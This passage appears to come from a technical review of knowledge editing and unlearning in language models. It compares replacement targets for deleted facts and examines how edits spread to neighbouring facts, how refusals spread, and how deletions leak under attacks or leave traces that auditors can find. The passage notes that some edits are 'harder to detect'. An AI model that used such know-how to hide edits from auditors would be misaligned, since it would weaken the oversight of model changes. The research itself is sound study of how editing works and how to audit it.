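If the keys are perpendicular and equally long, and C treats all directions alike, the sum of n keys is √n times as long as one key. The shared component is then √n times as strong as the component from a single edit, or about 32 times for 1,000 facts. If the false answers are instead drawn evenly from 60 cities, about 17 edits share each city, and each city's component is only about four times as strong as a single edit's. Real keys share some directions, which would probably strengthen the shared component,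 but differences between the "dummy" vectors for different subjects would weaken it.

This fits the results of Youssef and colleagues, who tried to reverse batches of 1,000 MEMIT edits whose false answers varied. Their best results restored 47% to 67% of the original outputs and required removing about 100 to 1,000 components. A shared target should concentrate more of the edit in one place.

Whether removing the shared component would restore the facts depends on what stage one did to the old values. Suppose stage one turned (2, 0) into (2, 3), adding a refusal and leaving "Seattle" unchanged. The residual is (0, 3). If that residual is the same for every deleted fact, removing it would restore them all. But if stage one turned (2, 0) into (0, 3), the residual is (−2, 3), and removing the shared part, (0, 3), would leave an output of (0, 0), with neither the refusal nor the fact.

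UniErase is the clearest case of a shared target, since it writes the same special token for every deleted question. Users of the edited model may notice that facts were deleted without any of this analysis, because the extra token is in the model's vocabulary. UniErase makes its edits with a version of AlphaEdit. Single edits made with AlphaEdit were hard to trace, but no one has tested whether it also hides a target that hundreds of edits share.

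An auditor could check for such a mark after a deletion, but finding it would prove only that somebody made the edit, since an edit from (2, 0) to (2, 3) leaves the same mark as one that removes the fact. A more relevant check is the classifier of Munis, Sabato and colleagues, which uses a model's attention patterns and word scores to sort data points into retained, forgotten and never seen. If a successful deletion should leave the model as though it had never learned the fact, the classifier should label the fact "never seen", and a label of "forgotten" would mean that the deletion had left a detectable trace.

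## How the target affects neighbouring facts and general ability

An edit that deletes the Space Needle's location can also change the model's answers about other Seattle landmarks. The replacement target partly determines how much those answers change, and the ROME update formula shows where the target enters the calculation.

### How an edit reaches other facts

For any other key k′, subtracting the old output from the new one leaves

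$$\hat W k' - Wk' = (v^* - Wk^*)\;\frac{k^{*T}C^{-1}k'}{k^{*T}C^{-1}k^*}$$

Only the first factor, the residual, depends on the target. The fraction is the *overlap* between the two keys. A key with an overlap of 1 receives the whole residual, and one with an overlap of 0 receives none of it.

In the two-dimensional example, let (0.6, 0.8) be the key of another Seattle landmark. Its overlap with the edited key, (1, 0), is 0.6. Before the edit, W maps this neighbour's key to (2.0, 0.8), where the first coordinate stands for "Seattle" and the second for whatever the edit writes. The table shows how the neighbour's output changes when the edit replaces the old value, (2, 0), with each of four new values.

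| New value | Residual | Neighbour's output after the edit | Length of the neighbour's shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | (0.8, 1.4) | 1.3 |
| (0, 3) | (−2, 3) | (0.8, 2.6) | 2.2 |
| (−2, 0) | (−4, 0) | (−0.4, 0.8) | 2.4 |
| (2, 3) | (0, 3) | (2.0, 2.6) | 1.8 |

Writing (0, 1) or (0, 3) removes "Seattle" from the edited fact and reduces the neighbour's "Seattle" component by the same amount. But (0, 3) is farther from the old value, so it moves the neighbour 1.6 times as far, and the new answer exceeds "Seattle" there by 1.8 instead of 0.6. Writing (−2, 0) overshoots, as fact erasure can, and removes the neighbour's "Seattle" component entirely. Writing (2, 3) adds a refusal to the old fact, so the neighbour keeps its full "Seattle" component, but the refusal outweighs it.

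In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured the overlaps between keys in six families of models, including GPT-J and Llama 3. Most overlaps were close to zero at every layer, but a few were large. They attribute this to models storing more facts than they have dimensions, so not every fact can have its own direction. Keys were closer to orthogonal in larger models, which should make it easier to edit one fact without affecting others.

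### Damage from a single deletion

Patil and colleagues measured the damage in the same experiments that gave the leakage rates. After each deletion, they asked the model about other subjects with the same relation and true answer as the deleted fact. The table shows the change in accuracy on these neighbouring facts, in percentage points.

| Replacement target | GPT-J, ROME | GPT-J, MEMIT | GPT-2 XL, ROME | GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | Llama-2, ROME |
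|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 3.2 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| "dummy" | 3.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 15.2 |
| Maximum entropy | 6.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 17.1 |
| Head-projection loss | 6.4 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 16.8 |
| Fact erasure | 8.7 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 16.2 |
| False answer | 9.6 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 15.5 |

With ROME on GPT-J, going from "I don't know" to "dummy" to fact erasure as the target hid the answer better from the head projection attack at each step, but also damaged more neighbouring facts. Maximum entropy leaked the least, yet did less damage than fact erasure. The false answer leaked the most and did the most damage. With MEMIT, maximum entropy did as much damage as fact erasure and leaked only slightly less.

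Editing GPT-J with ROME changed accuracy on randomly chosen facts by at most one point. The damage is therefore mostly local, as the formula predicts for keys with little overlap.

The false answer's poor result is harder to explain, because "Paris" is presumably closer to "Seattle" than "dummy" is, so its residual should be shorter and do less damage. But the test counts wrong answers, and a short push toward an answer that already scores high can change the output when a longer push toward a low-scoring one doesn't. Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a score of 10, "Paris" 8 and "dummy" −5, for both the Space Needle and its neighbour. The edit raises the target's score for the Space Needle to 12, which takes a push of 4 for "Paris" and 17 for "dummy". At an overlap of 0.6, the neighbour's score for "Paris" rises to 10.4 and overtakes "Seattle", but its score for "dummy" rises only to 5.2,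 which leaves the neighbour's answer correct.

On this account, a distant target moves the neighbours farther but changes fewer of their answers. The choice of neighbours also puts fact erasure at a disadvantage, because they all share the deleted answer and fact erasure makes that answer less likely.

The choice of target hardly matters on Llama-2, where every target changed accuracy by 15 to 17 points. This may be because ROME caps the size of the change to a value, and Patil and colleagues adjusted this cap for Llama-2 along with other settings. If the search reaches the cap for every target, all the residuals are equally long and move the neighbours equally far.

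Stronger edits also do more damage to other facts. A more aggressive version of Patil and colleagues' defence against rephrased questions changed accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 points and on random facts by 4.7. Constrained fine-tuning, which isn't closed-form, changed accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.0 points with fact erasure, but only 5.6 with "dummy".

### Four hundred deletions from Llama-2

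Hossain and Kagal tested different targets on a much longer list of deletions. They started with a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on all of TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, and tried to delete the answers to 400 questions, a tenth of the set. They compared the result with a model fine-tuned only on the other nine-tenths.

TOFU's utility score combines nine measurements of how well the model still answers questions about retained authors, real authors and the wider world. Its forgetting test compares the edited model with the reference on the relative probability each assigns to correct and incorrect answers to the deleted questions. The edited model passes if the test finds no significant difference between the two (p above 0.05). The last two columns of the table show how much the model's answers overlap with the true ones, from 0 to 1.

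| Method and target | Utility | Forgetting test (p) | Retained authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.614 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| ROME, "dummy" | 0.153 | 0.121 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| ROME, false answer | no result | no result | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| ROME, avoidant answer | no result | no result | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| IKE, "dummy" | 0.338 | below 0.001 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| IKE, false answer | 0.473 | 0.249 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
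| IKE, avoidant answer | 0.452 | below 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| WISE, all three targets | 0.603 to 0.612 | below 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gradient difference | 0.589 | below 0.001 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 0.538 | below 0.001 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Only ROME is a closed-form editor. With "dummy" as the target, the edited model passed the forgetting test but lost three-quarters of its utility. Utility is a harmonic mean of nine scores, so the lowest scores affect it most, but the ordinary average was also much lower, at 0.33 compared with 0.69 for the reference model. As with single edits, the damage was greatest for similar facts. Overlap with the true answers fell to 0.09 for the invented authors the model was meant to retain and 0.13 for real authors, but only to 0.63 for facts about the wider world.

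The edited model can also pass the test while answering very differently from the reference model, because the test compares only their preferences between prepared answers. On the deleted questions, the reference model's answers overlap with the true ones by 0.41, and the edited model's by 0.04.

Hossain and Kagal couldn't compute ROME's utility or forgetting scores for the two longer targets because of the missing outputs. Changing the learning rate and the cap on the size of the edit didn't help.

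The other editors aren't a fair comparison for ROME. The version of WISE that Hossain and Kagal used didn't apply its edits when the model generated text, so it gave the same answers as the model before any deletion. This explains both its high utility and its failed test. IKE's edits exist only in the prompt, so anyone who can leave them out of the prompt gets the deleted facts back.

### When the edits add up

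Four hundred successive ROME edits would probably have damaged the model whatever the target. Hu and colleagues put the limit for ROME and MEMIT at dozens or hundreds of edits. Li and colleagues saw the collapse start earlier when they wrote refusals into Llama-2. After only 20 ROME deletions, the share of words the model got right on retained questions fell from 0.82 to 0.27, compared with 0.74 after 20 AlphaEdit deletions.

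*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that accuracy on neighbouring facts declined steadily over long series of ordinary edits with either ROME or MEMIT. Models edited with ROME forgot almost three times as many earlier edits as models edited with MEMIT, and were more likely to be destabilised by a single bad edit.

Hu and colleagues derive the total effect of such a series. If edit i has residual rᵢ and overlap pᵢ with some other key, the output for that key moves by

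$$p_1r_1 + p_2r_2 + \dots + p_nr_n$$

They argue that this sum grows in proportion to the number of edits until the model fails, which requires the contributions to point the same way. But Hu and colleagues also found that overlaps average about zero. In that case many contributions should cancel, and the sum would typically grow only with the square root of the number of edits.

Neighbouring facts are less protected, because they resemble many of the deleted facts and most of their overlaps are probably positive. Whether the edits share a target should therefore matter for them. For example, if 1,000 deletions each have an overlap of 0.01 with the same neighbour, the neighbour moves by ten residuals when all the residuals are identical, but by only about a third of one when they point in unrelated directions.

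In a real series the total would stay lower, because earlier edits towards a shared target reduce the change that later edits must make. In the two-dimensional example, the neighbour's output was (0.8, 1.4) after the first edit wrote (0, 1). If the neighbour is the next fact to delete and its new value is also (0, 1), the residual has a length of 0.9, compared with 2.0 without the first edit.

This may be why ROME's "dummy" model kept some of its knowledge while the models with longer targets broke down. Each false answer was different, so every edit had to make a new change. The same process would spread "dummy" to retained authors, and the model's answers about them were almost all wrong.

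### One target for a whole batch

MEMIT computes a batch of edits together, so contributions can't pile up in this way within a batch. Suppose again that all n residuals contain the same vector r̄, the part that makes the shared target likely. This part moves the output for another key k′ by s(k′)r̄, where

$$s(k') = (k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_n)^T\left(C + KK^T\right)^{-1}k'$$

This is the formula for a least-squares detector, the linear function that comes closest to scoring 1 for every deleted subject and 0 for the subjects summarised in C. So with a single target, MEMIT in effect builds a detector for deleted subjects and writes the target wherever the detector responds.

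The amount of damage depends on which subjects are deleted. A random mixture gives the detector little to generalise from, but if the subjects are all of one kind, it will probably respond to that whole kind, including the members that should be kept. This fits Li and colleagues' tests on invented contracts, where AlphaEdit, which uses a similar formula, removed nearly all the contracts it was meant to keep along with the ones it was meant to delete. The refusals in those tests varied in wording but had much the same meaning.

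The nearest published test of this is in the MEMIT paper, which mixed facts from two relations in one batch. The pairs of relations covered all four combinations of same or different subject type and same or different object type. In each case, the mixed batch performed close to the average of the two relations edited separately, so variety in a batch seems neither to help nor to hurt. But these edits wrote many different objects, so the test doesn't cover giving thousands of subjects the same object.

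Two studies deleted facts in bulk, using end-of-text as the target for every fact. When Lin and colleagues deleted 1,000 facts, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit damaged neighbouring facts, while perplexity hardly changed. Wang and colleagues used MEMIT to delete a much larger set of Wikipedia facts and found little loss of reasoning ability. However, they didn't report accuracy on neighbouring facts, and a test of general ability can miss most of the damage to them.

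Neither study repeated the deletion with varied targets. Running MEMIT twice on the same 1,000 facts, once with end-of-text as the target for every fact and once with a different false answer for each, would show whether sharing a target damages more neighbouring facts.

Editors could also reduce the damage by aiming for a lower probability. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025), which tests series of up to 10,000 edits, reports that GPT-2 XL edited with AlphaEdit gave edited facts a probability of 0.98, compared with 0.39 for facts it learned in training. An edit that stopped at 0.39 would usually need a shorter residual, so it should disturb other facts less and be harder to detect.

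### When refusals spread

A refusal can also spread to questions the model should still answer. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* gives a reason for this in gradient-based training. Training the model to answer "I don't know" to questions it should forget also makes that answer likely for similar questions it should keep answering. The training barely lowers the probability of the original answers, and the usual penalties for damage don't prevent the spread. In the two-dimensional example, the value (2, 3) had the same effect on the neighbour, whose fact was still stored but whose output became a refusal.

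*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) measured how far refusals spread. The researchers trained a model by gradient descent to answer "No idea" to questions about five historical events, such as the Challenger disaster and the Cod Wars (fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland). They then asked it 400 questions about related events, each in ten wordings. None of the answers contained the exact phrase "No idea", but 3.4% were other refusals and 0.8% were garbled repetitions of refusal words. The combined rate ranged from 0.5% for questions about other space missions to 9.0% for questions on topics close to the Cod Wars.

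These rates are low, but training had used the same 400 questions as examples of what to keep. Refusals may be more common on related questions it didn't cover. The researchers also tried "Don't know that" as the target. It deleted the facts just as completely, but they didn't report whether it spread any further.

In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that weren't used in training, and sorted the questions by how close they were to the deleted topic. For the Challenger disaster, the closest group covered other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama-3.2 answered correctly after four topics were deleted one after another. All the methods use gradient descent. JensUn is the method from *Unlearning That Lasts*, and JensUn++ is its successor.

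| Method | Aims at a refusal | Closest facts | Related topics | Distant topics | Gibberish on deleted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 44.0 | 42.5 | 57.2 | 0.4 |
| Gradient difference | no | 17.3 | 37.2 | 47.0 | 84.1 |
| NPO | no | 24.0 | 30.9 | 45.4 | 25.3 |
| PDU | no | 30.7 | 40.6 | 56.4 | 79.6 |
| JensUn | yes | 25.3 | 38.2 | 53.0 | 77.2 |
| JensUn++ | yes | 38.7 | 40.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |

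Every method did the most damage to the closest facts. JensUn lost 18.7 points on those facts and JensUn++ lost 5.3, though both aim at a refusal, so that choice of target doesn't explain the differences between methods. PDU, which specifies no replacement, lost more than JensUn++ but less than JensUn.

The examples of what to keep mattered at least as much. In a separate test on the Challenger disaster alone, Peleg and colleagues took these examples from related topics and included none about the shuttle. Accuracy on the closest facts fell from 44% to zero for four of the six methods, including JensUn++. Most methods also failed on unrelated questions containing the word "Challenger", such as which of its letters is the first to appear twice.

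Closed-form editors similarly protect only what the Wikipedia sample in C happens to cover. A developer could add the keys of known neighbours to C with extra weight, which would lower their overlap with the deleted fact's key. That wouldn't protect other facts about the same subject, because they share that key.

For those facts, the new value itself has to provide the protection. A developer could add questions about the Space Needle's height and architect to ROME's loss, alongside its one neutral prompt, so that stage one optimizes for a value that changes the city without changing those answers. But each added prompt restricts the search further and could make the deleted answer easier to recover, as happened when Patil and colleagues added paraphrases.
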